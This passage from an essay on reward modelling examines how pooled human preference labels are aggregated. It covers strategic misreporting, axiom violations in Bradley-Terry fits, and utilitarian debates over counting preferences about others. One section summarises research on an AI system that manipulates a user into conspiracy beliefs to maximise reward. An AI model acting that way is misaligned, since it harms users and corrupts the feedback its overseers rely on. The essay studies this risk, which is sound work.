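A rule based on ranks also gives raters a reason to misreport. In the example with three answers, the polite directions came first because everyone chose them over the curt ones. An objector who understood the rule would see that each of these honest votes helps the polite directions outrank the refusal. If all 45 objectors chose the curt directions instead, the polite directions would win only 55 of 100 votes against them. Their average would fall to 50, and the refusal would come first with 55. At least 36 of the 45 objectors would have to misreport to change the winner.

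Siththaranjan and colleagues take this point from the literature on Borda count and do not claim to have observed raters labelling strategically. Doing so would be hard for a paid crowdworker, who rarely knows which other pairs are in the dataset or how others will label them. The risk is greater where a company publicly invites people to shape a system's behaviour, because campaigners could organize. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

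The same labels could also be sincere. An objector may prefer curt directions because he hopes they will discourage the user. He would then be reporting a genuine preference about someone else, and his label would affect the scores exactly as a tactical vote would.

### A unanimous preference can lose

Even when every rater prefers one answer to another, standard reward model training can give the preferred answer a lower score, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved. Under Borda count, the preferred answer scores higher if each rater ranks the answers consistently, because it wins at least as often against every other opponent. Applying this result to a reward model assumes that the model can score each answer independently. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others.

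*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) studies linear rewards. Each answer has a fixed list of numerical features, and the reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. This severely restricts how the model can rank answers. In the paper's example, three answers have positions 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order, but it can't put the middle one first.

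The failure can occur even when a suitable linear reward exists. Suppose the reward has two features, help with gambling and courtesy. Two thirds of raters are users, who give help a weight of 1 and courtesy a weight of 3. The rest are objectors, who give help a weight of −1 and courtesy a weight of 0. Every rater compares every pair among four answers. The last column shows the scores from a Bradley-Terry fit, with weights of about 0.34 on help and 0.20 on courtesy.

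| Answer | Help | Courtesy | Users' score | Objectors' score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full directions | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| Partial directions | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| Plain refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firmer, kinder refusal | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers the firmer, kinder refusal to the plain one, users for its kindness and objectors for its firmness, but the fitted reward ranks it below the plain one.

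The cause is disagreement over the other answers. Most raters prefer directions to a refusal, so the fit gives help a positive weight, and the firmer refusal scores slightly lower because it offers less help. Increasing the weight on courtesy would correct the order of the refusals but worsen the fit elsewhere, because courtesy also separates the directions from the refusals. The two refusals are so alike that ranking them wrongly has almost no effect on the fit. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the situation to spending a limited budget. Disagreement limits how large the scores can be without worsening the fit, and comparisons that are common or involve large differences have more influence over how the fit sets scores within that limit.

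Ge and colleagues used six answers in their proof, and Hollender and Kraiczy showed that four are enough. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof contains an incorrect value for one group's weights, but correcting it leaves the theorem intact. The theorem assumes a linear reward on fixed features and a training penalty that is convex, meaning that its graph never curves downwards. The Bradley-Terry penalty and most of the usual alternatives are convex. The raters in the proof have linear preferences and rank every answer, so nonlinear preferences and missing data can't explain the result.

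The assumption about the reward model is the least realistic, because developers often train the features along with the final weights, which gives the model far more freedom. Hollender and Kraiczy found that the problem persists even for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. But these results prove that a bad case exists without estimating how often one occurs, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Large groups of raters are also seldom unanimous.

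Nasipuri and colleagues tested linear rewards on real labels from the Machine Deliberation dataset and counted how often the scores contradicted a unanimous or majority preference. Their method produced about 16% fewer contradictions than the standard Bradley-Terry fit, which must therefore have produced a fair number. The count doesn't separate unanimous preferences from bare majorities, and it isn't evidence about large reward models.

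### Choosing the raters and the pairs

A developer influences all these results before training begins by choosing which raters to recruit. In the gambling example, the refusal wins by ten labels. With 35 objectors instead of 45, the two answers would tie, and with 34 the directions would win. The training procedure doesn't determine the right number of objectors. The gap would be +1.10 in favour of the directions if a company recruited only people who had asked about gambling, and −1.10 if it recruited only people who never gamble.

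Pooling also gives each label equal weight, so a rater who labels 1,000 pairs has 100 times the influence of one who labels ten. In Anthropic's early dataset, 28 of the 115 raters made most of the comparisons, so a strong opinion among those 28 about what other people should read could outweigh the opposite opinion among the other 87.

The choice of answers to compare matters just as much. In the version of the Borda theorem that Halpern and colleagues prove, an answer's score depends on how often it beats other answers, and the answers most likely to be drawn for comparison count the most. In the earlier example, the polite directions score higher than the refusal if the curt directions make up more than a tenth of the answers drawn, and lower if they make up less. The developer could therefore change the system's answer to a contested question about gambling by adjusting how often raters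 see the curt directions.

Developers rarely choose that proportion on purpose. The language models that write the answers tend to produce many versions of the same reply. Halpern and colleagues observe that the number of versions in the dataset depends largely on how the developer generates and filters them, and that adding near-duplicates can change the scores. They describe a correction by Procaccia and co-authors that gives less weight to answers that have many similar answers in the dataset. The correction requires a measure of how similar two answers are, and the choice of measure affects the result.

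The reward model's features have a similar influence. Dong and colleagues show that these features determine which answers count as separate options. If the features don't distinguish polite directions from curt ones, both must get the same score, and the extra votes for politeness can no longer raise the polite version's score above the refusal's. More detailed features preserve more of the raters' distinctions, but they can also expose more circular majorities that no single score can fit.

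Choosing pairs carefully can restore some guarantees. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions in the space of features equally and the differences between answers are all the same size. Even then, the reward can contradict a majority preference. Real datasets are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly, but developers could get closer to them by choosing pairs more evenly or giving some comparisons more weight in training.

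## Can one score represent a preference about preferences?

A reward model takes only a prompt and an answer as input. This is enough to represent an objector's preference but not a deferrer's, because the answer a deferrer favours also depends on what other people want.

### The missing input

The score is a function r(x, y) of the prompt x and the answer y. If a rater has a preference about other people's preferences, her utility u(x, y, w) also depends on w, which is what those people want. When she labels a pair of answers, she chooses based on the value of w at the time, but the training data contains only her choice and not w. The fitted score therefore reflects her preference given that value of w, and it stays the same if w later changes.

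Suppose the 15 deferrers in the gambling example side with whatever most people who ask about gambling want. The 40 raters with a personal stake are typical of those people, and 30 of the 40 want directions. The deferrers therefore choose the directions (A), and the 100 labels split into 45 for the directions and 55 for the refusal (B), as before.

A year later, many gamblers have become worried about debt, and fewer than half of the people who ask still want directions. If the deferrers labelled the pair again, all 15 would choose B. With the other 85 labels unchanged, the split would be 30 for A and 70 for B. A reward model fitted to the new labels would score A about 0.85 below B, since ln(30/70) ≈ −0.85, while the existing model still scores A 0.20 below B. Under the ideal training formula with β at 10, the system would give directions about 0.02% of the time with the new scores, down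 from about 12%.

The refusal was already ahead, so in this case the old scores are wrong only about the size of its lead. With 30 objectors instead of 45, the directions would have led by 45 to 40 at first and would now trail by 30 to 55, but the reward model's old scores would still favour them.

When an own-user gives up gambling, her preference changes and so does one label. The deferrers follow the same rule throughout, yet all 15 of their labels change at once when the share of people who want directions drops from 51% to 49%. If the developer had collected half the labels before the drop and half after it, the pooled share for A would be 37.5%, which is wrong for both periods.

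Most preferences depend on facts missing from the prompt. A rater who likes a restaurant recommendation, for example, would change her label if the restaurant closed. In that sense, w is also hidden context. But a developer can look up whether a restaurant is open, whereas the evidence about w was in the labels of the 40 raters with a stake, and pooling removed any sign of which raters those were. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that aligning a system with a person's rewards assumes, among other things, that preferences are "acontextual" and "asocial", but a deferrer's preference depends on both context and other people.

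### Quitters and second-order desires

The best-known account of second-order preferences like the quitters' comes from a 1971 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* summarizes its terms for students. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that actually produces action. A second-order volition is the wish for a particular desire to be one's will. Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a "wanton".

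Someone trying to quit gambling wants to gamble and also wants to keep her money. These first-order desires conflict, and she has a second-order volition that the desire to keep her money should determine what she does. If she gambles anyway, she is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes a drug because of a desire he doesn't want to act on. A wanton could have the same two desires without caring which one he acted on.

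The refusal supports the quitter's volition, but she will probably still want to gamble after reading it. If she also has a second-order desire to lose the urge altogether, she might prefer an answer that helped her lose it. Neither answer in the pair does that, so she can't express this desire through her label.

The 30 own-users might differ among themselves too. Of three who all choose A, one might be glad to be a gambler, another might never have thought about it, and a third might be ashamed of it but ask for directions anyway.

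### Which desire does a label report?

If the quitters had labelled the answers while tempted to gamble, some might have chosen A. If six of the ten had done so, A would have won by 51 to 49, even though nobody's considered view had changed.

Researchers often describe such conflicts as being between an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) gives an example in which system 1 learns from a few donuts that donuts are delicious, but doesn't account for the long-term harm of breaking a diet. System 2 can include that harm in a plan. The paper says this division gives a clear measure of whether someone is better off, provided that system 2's utility is the person's true utility.

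*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that wanting to live by one's calm, informed choices is itself a second-order preference. Someone who values spontaneity may not have it, yet many theories identify a person's real interests with what they would want after calm reflection and with full information. A developer who assumes that reflective preferences always take priority is therefore choosing a second-order preference for the rater.

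Observers can sometimes infer a considered preference from behaviour that seems to contradict it. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people saw someone choose a donut store more often than a vegetarian cafe, yet 54% inferred that the person preferred the cafe, close to the 59% probability that the paper's model gave. This was apparently because they thought the person was planning around temptation. A label on one pair of answers records only one choice, like a single visit to one of the two shops, so it doesn't show any such plan.

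Much of the research on this problem concerns online platforms, which infer what people want from how long they spend on something. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a model in which users have long sessions but get very little from them. Higher engagement can leave them better or worse off, depending on how the content changes.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what such users can do about it. In this model, system 2 decides whether to open an item and system 1 decides how long to stay. Suppose tempting items hold a user for ten minutes on average and useful ones for four. If she always opens the useful items, she must open fewer than 40% of the tempting ones for the platform to get more of her time from the useful ones. She gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, which is worthwhile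 only if she looks far enough ahead. A button that takes a little effort to press and signals "I don't want this" makes the task much easier.

Shirali says that training language models with the Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that people's preferences are consistent. The risk that they aren't is probably smaller with paid raters than with platform users. Someone quitting gambling isn't about to visit a casino when she compares two answers at her desk, so her label may well reflect her considered view. If she asked the same question late one night and got a refusal, she might press the thumbs-down button. A developer that trained on both kinds of feedback would then be using conflicting preferences from the same person.

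*Aggregation* notes that raters' answers also vary with fatigue, mood and the examples they have just seen. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much answers vary when people judge what should happen to others. Participants compared pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and decided which should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answers to the repeated comparisons about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

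Some participants seemed to switch to simpler rules that used fewer facts about the patients, while others' choices varied in ways that looked random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but that choices alone are a poor guide to which of the two caused a change. Deferrers' choices can also reverse without either reflection or tiredness, because other people's wishes have changed.

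### When the AI system changes what people want

In the gambling example, worries about debt changed what people wanted. An AI system's own answers could do the same, and the deferrers' labels would offer no protection, because deferrers choose whatever most askers want. Suppose 48% of the people who ask want directions, so the deferrers choose the refusal. If the system makes gambling sound so appealing that the share rises to 52%, the deferrers will choose the directions in the next round of labelling, and the new reward model will score directions higher.

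*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of this problem. The usual model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The paper's model has a separate reward function for each "cognitive state" the person might be in, and the system's actions can change that cognitive state. Each reward function can score any action, including one taken while the person is in a different cognitive state.

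In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The reward for each action differs between his two reward functions.

| Bob's cognitive state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system maximizes the sum of Bob's scores at each step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns 100, while doing nothing earns 30. So a system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he strongly objects at the start.

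Using only Bob's initial reward function avoids this result if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They suggest that learning a reward model and then optimizing it can be understood as using initial rewards in this way.

A fixed score has the advantage that a system cannot raise it by changing what people want. But the system may still change what they want as a side effect. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximizes his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

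Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found problems with all of them. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system must therefore do nothing, which seems right. But Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but wants the nudges once she is energized. The cautious objective rules out these nudges too, and no objective based on the numbers alone can both leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.

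The paper finds that developers face a trade-off. They can allow only influence that every version of a person would accept, which may leave a system with little to do, or they can decide for themselves which kinds of influence are legitimate and risk getting it wrong. The paper's deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often real systems would face this choice.

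### Could a reward model infer what people want?

A reward model built from a large language model could perhaps infer w from the prompt, since language models contain a great deal of information about people. This can work when w is what the individual user wants. If the user asks to be turned away, the prompt contains w, and the reward model can score the refusal higher for that prompt than for others. To learn the difference reliably, it needs labels on prompts with and without such a request.

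It is harder for one score to represent a preference that depends on what most people want. The prompt "Where can I gamble legally?" is the same before and after public opinion changes, so the score can't reflect the change unless the prompt also includes a recent survey result or some recent choices by people who ask about gambling.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that reward models that always give the same prompt and answer the same score perform worse when the population's preferences change, and recover only with new training. It proposes a reward model that also receives a small set of observed preferences and adapts its scores to them.

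For the deferrers, those observations would have to come from people with a stake. A sample that matched all 100 original raters would show 45% in favour of directions, although 75% of those with a stake wanted them. A small sample could also mislead. If the true share among people who ask had fallen to 45%, a random sample of ten of them would still show a majority for directions about 26% of the time.

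The training labels would also need to cover different values of w. If the developer collected every label while most people who asked wanted directions, the deferrers' labels would fit the rule "give directions" as well as the rule "give whatever most people want". A large model might adopt the second rule because of its general knowledge, but the labels would not favour it.

For people quitting gambling, the prompt could include an earlier instruction, such as to refuse all future questions about where to gamble. Second-order preferences may be stable enough for this to be useful. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), passing a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants to eat without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish. But people also withdraw their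 instructions. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and help her order some. Even with both preferences in the prompt, the reward model still needs a rule for which should prevail.

Giving the reward model up-to-date information about w would also let the system earn more reward by changing what people want, which a fixed score prevents. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about adding a person's cognitive state to the inputs of a single reward function. Either the system maximizes the person's satisfaction at each moment, as in Bob's case, or the developer still has to choose whose evaluation counts. They suggest that letting reward functions evaluate changes in preferences directly may help. A deferrer could then want people to get what they ask for unless the system had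 talked them into it. To apply that preference, the reward model would need information about what the user wanted before and what the system had told them since.

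## Should preferences about other people count at all?

In the gambling example, the directions would beat the refusal if the developer dropped the labels of the 60 raters who have no personal stake. Economists and philosophers argued about this kind of choice long before reward models existed. Utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up how good it is for each person, or how much each person wants it, so they have to decide which preferences belong in the sum. Several have left out some or all preferences about other people.

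### Double counting

One reason for leaving them out is arithmetical. Let a person's welfare, w, be how well their own life goes. Let their utility, u, be how strongly they favour an outcome, taking into account everything they care about. The two are equal for someone who cares only about their own life. In general,

u_i = w_i + Σ_j a_ij w_j

where a_ij is the weight that person i gives to the welfare of another person j. A positive weight means concern and a negative one means hostility.

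Suppose Ben and Cal care about Ann and each give her welfare a weight of 0.5, while Ann dislikes Cal and gives his welfare a weight of −0.5. Each row of the table shows how one person's utility depends on everyone's welfare, except the last row, which adds up each column.

| | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Cal's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ben's utility | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
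| Cal's utility | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of utilities | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Adding up utilities gives Ann's welfare four times the weight of Cal's. Ann's welfare counts once through her own utility and another half through each of the two people who care about her, for a total weight of 2. Cal's weight falls to 0.5 because Ann dislikes him. Ben, whom nobody likes or dislikes, keeps a weight of 1.

Suppose that a benefit can go either to Ann, who would gain one unit of welfare, or to Cal, who would gain 1.5. Total welfare is higher if Cal gets it, but total utility rises by 2 if Ann gets it and by only 0.75 if Cal does. Giving the benefit to Cal would raise total utility more only if he gained more than four units of welfare.

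The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives an example in which adding utilities puts a woman at a disadvantage because she is generous. She gives a man's welfare a weight of 0.5, while he cares only about himself. Outcome x gives him a welfare of 2 and her 7. Outcome y gives him 6 and her 2. Her utility is 8 in x and 5 in y, so she prefers x even after allowing for her concern for him. Total welfare is also higher in x, by 9 to 8. Yet total utility is higher in y, by 11 to 10, only because she cares about him.

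The best-known argument for adding utilities, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, doesn't settle whether the utilities should represent what people prefer or what is good for them. Suppose moral judgments and individual judgments about risky prospects both obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and whatever is better for everyone is better overall. Then one prospect is better than another exactly when it has the higher weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi stated this in terms of what people prefer. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) follows the philosopher John Broome in restating it in terms of what is good for each person. The mathematics is the same, but Ben's concern for Ann enters the sum only if the utilities represent preferences.

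### Concern for other people's utility

Ben might care about whether Ann gets what she wants, as the deferrers do with gamblers, instead of about her welfare. Each person's utility then depends on other people's utilities:

u = w + Au, which gives u = (I − A)⁻¹ w

where u and w list everyone's utility and welfare, A is the table of weights a_ij, and I is the identity matrix. With the same weights as before, the sum of utilities now gives Ann's welfare a weight of 1.6, Ben's 1 and Cal's 0.2. Ann is worth eight times as much as Cal, compared with four times before.

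The 1.6 is the total change in utility when Ann gets one extra unit of welfare. Her utility rises by 1, and Ben's and Cal's rise by 0.5 each. But Ann dislikes Cal doing well, so her utility falls by 0.25, which lowers Ben's and Cal's by 0.125 each. Cal's fall then raises Ann's utility slightly, and so on. The changes add up to 2 − 0.5 + 0.125 − …, which approaches 1.6.

The rounds of concern correspond to the series I + A + A² + …, which converges to (I − A)⁻¹ when every eigenvalue of A has an absolute value below 1. This holds whenever each person's weights on other people, ignoring minus signs, add up to less than 1. In the example, no one's weights add up to more than 0.5.

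Stronger concern can make the sum meaningless. If two people each weight the other's utility by *a*, their total utility is their total welfare divided by 1 − *a*. The multiplier is 2 when *a* is 0.5 and 10 when *a* is 0.9. When *a* is 1, the equations usually have no solution. When *a* is 1.2, the formula gives a multiplier of −5, which would mean that making either person better off lowers the total.

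### Extra votes in pooled labels

A reward model trained on pooled labels learns from people's choices rather than a sum of their utilities, so concern for others affects the result only when it changes what somebody chooses. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal compare two answers. One would give Ann one unit of welfare, and the other would give Cal 1.5 units. If all three considered only their own welfare, Ann and Cal would choose different answers and Ben would have no reason to choose either. With the original weights, Ben chooses the answer that helps Ann, and it wins by two labels to one.

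Ben would vote the same way if his concern for Ann were 0.01 instead of 0.5. Cal's concern for Ann adds 0.5 to her weight in the sum of utilities but has no effect on the labels, because he still gains more from the other answer. Ann's dislike of Cal has no effect either, since she would choose her own benefit anyway. Her dislike would matter if she had nothing at stake and could vote against an answer that helped him.

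In pooled labels, then, double counting means extra votes, mostly from people with no stake of their own. In the gambling example, each own-user has at most one vote, but the deferrers add 15 votes on the same side and the objectors add 45 on the other. In Ng's example, by contrast, the two people would choose different outcomes, so their labels would tie and the woman's generosity would make no difference.

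### Feelings about others and concern for them

Ng concludes that society should add up welfare instead of preferences, but he still counts some of what people feel about each other. When somebody feels bad because people are suffering in Africa, their own welfare falls. Ng calls this "minding" and counts it because it is part of that person's welfare. He uses "concerning" for somebody's willingness to accept lower welfare so that others can have more, and he leaves it out because the sum already includes the other people's welfare in full.

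Economists had told Ng that pure concern for others was impossible, since anyone who chooses to help must be happier for it. He answers with a thought experiment in which the Devil makes you press one of two buttons. Button A gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. Button B gives you 999 trillion units and everyone else a pleasant life. You will forget this world and never hear from the others, so you can't later feel guilty or pleased about your choice. Ng expects most people to press B, although it leaves them slightly worse off.

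A rater is in a similar position, though with much less at stake. He will never find out whether a user reached the casino, so his choice between the two answers can hardly be an attempt to spare his own feelings. Most of what objectors and deferrers contribute is probably what Ng calls concern, which Ng would leave out.

The case for including minding is clearest when people have close ties. Ng imagines two people drawing lots to decide which of them must die. They are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who would grieve for her. He thinks most people would hope that the woman with the relatives survives. The relatives' grief is their own suffering, so counting it isn't double counting. He uses the same point against Dworkin and others who would exclude every preference about other people, arguing that a mother's sorrow at her child's death may cause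 her more suffering than starvation would.

Because Ng's rule counts feelings, it also counts the misery of people who are unhappy that their neighbours gamble. Less attractively, this means enough objectors could outweigh the gamblers. Ng accepts that society may have to disregard many such feelings because of practical difficulties and bad side effects, but he sets those problems aside. The economist James Mirrlees, in an essay in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*, proposed ignoring some such feelings when a person "could just decide not to be unhappy" about what somebody else does. That may be fair to a man who dislikes other people's reading, but it would be absurd to expect a grieving mother to decide not to be unhappy.

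Some objectors don't fit either of Ng's categories. A man may want nobody to gamble even if gambling makes them happier and even if he never thinks about it again. He gives the gamblers' welfare no weight, so he isn't counting it twice. Ng defines any preference that departs from one's own welfare as irrational unless ignorance or concern for others' welfare explains it, so he would discount this one as well. But he admits that some readers may question the word "irrational", and the definition gives no independent reason to think the man is wrong.

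### Hostile preferences and kind ones

Harsanyi sets a different limit on which preferences count. In a 1977 essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he defends preference utilitarianism, the view that society should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. He relies on preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good or bad for that person. By "wants" he means the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. Under this definition, someone's objection to gambling would not count if he held it only because he greatly overestimated how many gamblers fall into debt.

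Harsanyi excludes preferences that come from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite. Someone with hostile feelings remains a member of the moral community, but Harsanyi excludes the part of his personality that holds those feelings. He cites J. J. C. Smart, another utilitarian, for the contrary view.

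The argument from goodwill gives no reason to exclude kind preferences, such as a deferrer's wish that strangers get what they ask for, but Harsanyi later excluded them. In a note in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he says that the social utility function should leave out "all other external preferences", along with a person's wishes about remote parts of the universe. Ng reports that Harsanyi took the same position in 1995 and expressly excluded altruistic preferences, and supposes that his reason was multiple counting.

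This is a little surprising, because Harsanyi insists in the same paper that altruism is real. He uses parents who make sacrifices for their children to argue that people want more than their own happiness, and he lets people's concern for family and close friends count towards their individual utility. He seems to think that a parent's concern helps determine how well the parent's life goes by the parent's own standards, but that society shouldn't add it to the child's own claim.

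Preference autonomy may be a better reason than multiple counting for excluding nosy preferences, whether kind or hostile. If each person's own wants decide what is good for that person, an objector has no authority over what is good for a gambler. Harsanyi comes close to saying this when he calls it a "morally unacceptable imposition" to ask a competent adult to live by our preferences instead of their own. Unlike the multiple-counting argument, this argument applies to a person who has never thought about gamblers' welfare.

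A developer who wanted to exclude only hostile preferences would need a way to recognize them. Harsanyi mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought we need respect only "legitimate" interests, and complains that Nelson never gave a clear criterion for legitimacy. An objector who chooses the refusal because he despises gamblers produces the same label as one who chooses it because gambling ruined his sister.

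The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought this debate into AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and that start out uncertain what those preferences are. His list of unsolved problems includes the "preferences of evil individuals", for which he cites Harsanyi, and preferences for being better off than others. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) treats altruism and malice much as the equation above does, with a positive or negative weight on another person's well-being. In the book, he suggests that designers might cautiously favour the victims of sadism, but he finds envy and pride harder to deal with because they are so common.

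The algebra shows why envy is awkward. Suppose that Ann is now indifferent to Cal's welfare in itself but resents his being better off than she is. Her utility is

u_A = w_A − e(w_C − w_A) = (1 + e)w_A − e·w_C

where e measures her envy. Her envy puts a negative weight on Cal's welfare, just as malice would. If a designer deleted only the negative term, Ann's own welfare would keep a weight of 1 + e, so she would count for more than a person without envy. The designer would have to remove both effects, and would need to know that envy caused them. Someone who wants a raise because a colleague got one may be envious, or may have a fair complaint about unequal pay.

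### Equal treatment

Dworkin argues that counting external preferences is unfair. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he considers a town that must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes, or because they think the theatre is immoral. If the town counts their preferences, each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from that of an admirer. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, Dworkin concludes that people's right to equal consideration requires society to respect their personal preferences but not their external ones.

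Utilitarianism seems fair because it gives everybody's preferences the same weight. Once external preferences are counted, a person's chance of getting what he wants also depends on how much other people respect him or approve of his way of life. An unpopular minority can then fail to get what it wants even if granting it would leave nobody else worse off.

Dworkin didn't think a legislature could simply subtract these preferences, because they are mixed up with personal ones. A white law student who wants white classmates has a preference about his own education, but it may depend on contempt for black students. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) treats such cases separately in a discussion of "laundering", the removal of objectionable preferences before adding up the rest. Dworkin's remedy was to give people rights that put certain decisions beyond the majority's reach.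 *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (Dworkin, 1981) contrasts this strategy with one based on goals. The goal-based argument against censorship is that it does more harm than good in the long run, while the rights-based argument is that it can be wrong even if society would be better off with it.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected Dworkin's argument in *Between Utility and Rights*, a 1979 essay reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992). Hart denied that counting external preferences is double counting. The resident who never swims has one preference about the pool, and the town counts it once. Ignoring it would undercount him. Hart also denied that people who lose a vote because of others' external preferences are being treated as inferior, since there may just be too few of them to win. And he thought Dworkin had misidentified what is wrong with denying people important freedoms, because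 a government that took away everyone's religious freedom equally would still be doing something terrible.

The example of Ann, Ben and Cal helps show where Hart and Dworkin differ. Hart is right that the sum of utilities counts each person's preferences once, but the sum also gives Ann's welfare a weight of 2. When people care about each other, giving them an equal say in a decision can give their interests unequal weight. Pooling labels is meant, at most, to give people an equal say.

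Dworkin later gave the argument a form that relies less on counting. He imagined a community in which many people think that a woman called Sarah deserves to have her preferences count twice as much as anyone else's. A utilitarian who acted on their view would contradict utilitarianism, which holds that everyone's preferences count equally. The same goes for a Nazi who wants Jewish people's preferences to count for less. The utilitarian must regard the Nazi's theory as false, so she can't let his support for it change the result.

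*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) questions whether this is a contradiction. If the Nazi's preference won because enough people shared it, the result would be justified on utilitarian grounds, which would undermine his claim that his theory was true. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it would not help the people whose preferences then counted for less. The paper also notes that Dworkin's argument might justify so many rights against other people's pursuit of their own ends that the idea of a right would become trivial. It mentions an alternative from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who would exclude moralistic preferences because laws based on them take away people's autonomy.

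T. M. Scanlon's essay *Rights, Goals and Fairness*, also in Nino's collection, defends rights without requiring anyone to sort preferences by motive. Scanlon thinks many rights exist to give people an acceptable share of control over important parts of their lives. To defend a right, one must show what would probably happen without it, why that would be unacceptable, and how the right would change it. A user could therefore claim some control over what an AI system tells him about legal activities, whatever the objectors' motives. The claim would be weaker if his control exposed other people to serious danger.

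Hart's complaint about undercounting is weaker for paid raters than for voters. A resident has a claim to a say in what his town builds, but a person hired to compare answers has a similar claim only if the developer has given the raters authority over the system, which is one of the three roles Coyne describes. If the raters are there to supply evidence, a developer can ignore some of their labels without wronging them, provided it has good reason to think those labels are poor evidence.

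### Reasons for counting them

Much of morality consists of preferences about other people. A rule that excluded them all would exclude both the objectors' wish to stop strangers from gambling and the deferrers' wish to let strangers decide for themselves. It would also exclude a rater's wish that an assistant not help a manager discriminate against women, unless the rater was a woman who might work for him. Defenders of exclusion can reply that the women affected have self-regarding preferences, and that these are reason enough to condemn the discrimination. Likewise, refusing to give out bomb-making instructions can be justified without nosy preferences, because nearly everyone has a self-regarding preference not to be blown up.

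This reply assumes that the people affected are in the pool and know what they want. Sen and Williams argue in their introduction that something can be valuable to a person who doesn't desire it. Someone living under a harsh regime may lack the courage to want freedom, or may never have had the chance to learn what it is. Outsiders' wish for him to be free may then be a better guide to his interests than his own stated preferences.

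Some people never become raters. Young children don't label training data, and the victim of a fraud has no vote on whether an assistant should help write the fraudulent email. The double-counting objection assumes that the sum already includes everyone's welfare. Ng himself says that concern for others shouldn't count "if the welfare of these others are already fully concerned for".

Suppose that Ann isn't in the pool, and return to the original weights. Only Ben's and Cal's utilities are left to add:

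u_B + u_C = (w_B + 0.5w_A) + (w_C + 0.5w_A) = w_A + w_B + w_C

All three people's welfare now has a weight of 1. Leaving out Ben's and Cal's concern for Ann would reduce her weight to zero. The weights are equal only because two people happen to care about her at 0.5 each. If ten people cared about her that much, her weight would be 5. Other people's concern is therefore an unreliable substitute for a person's own vote, but it may be the only substitute available to someone without a vote.

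Preferences about other people can also carry information. A debt counsellor may choose the refusal because of what she knows about gambling, and her choice would be just as informative if she didn't care about gamblers. This is a reason to treat her choice as evidence about harm, not to add her wishes to the users'.

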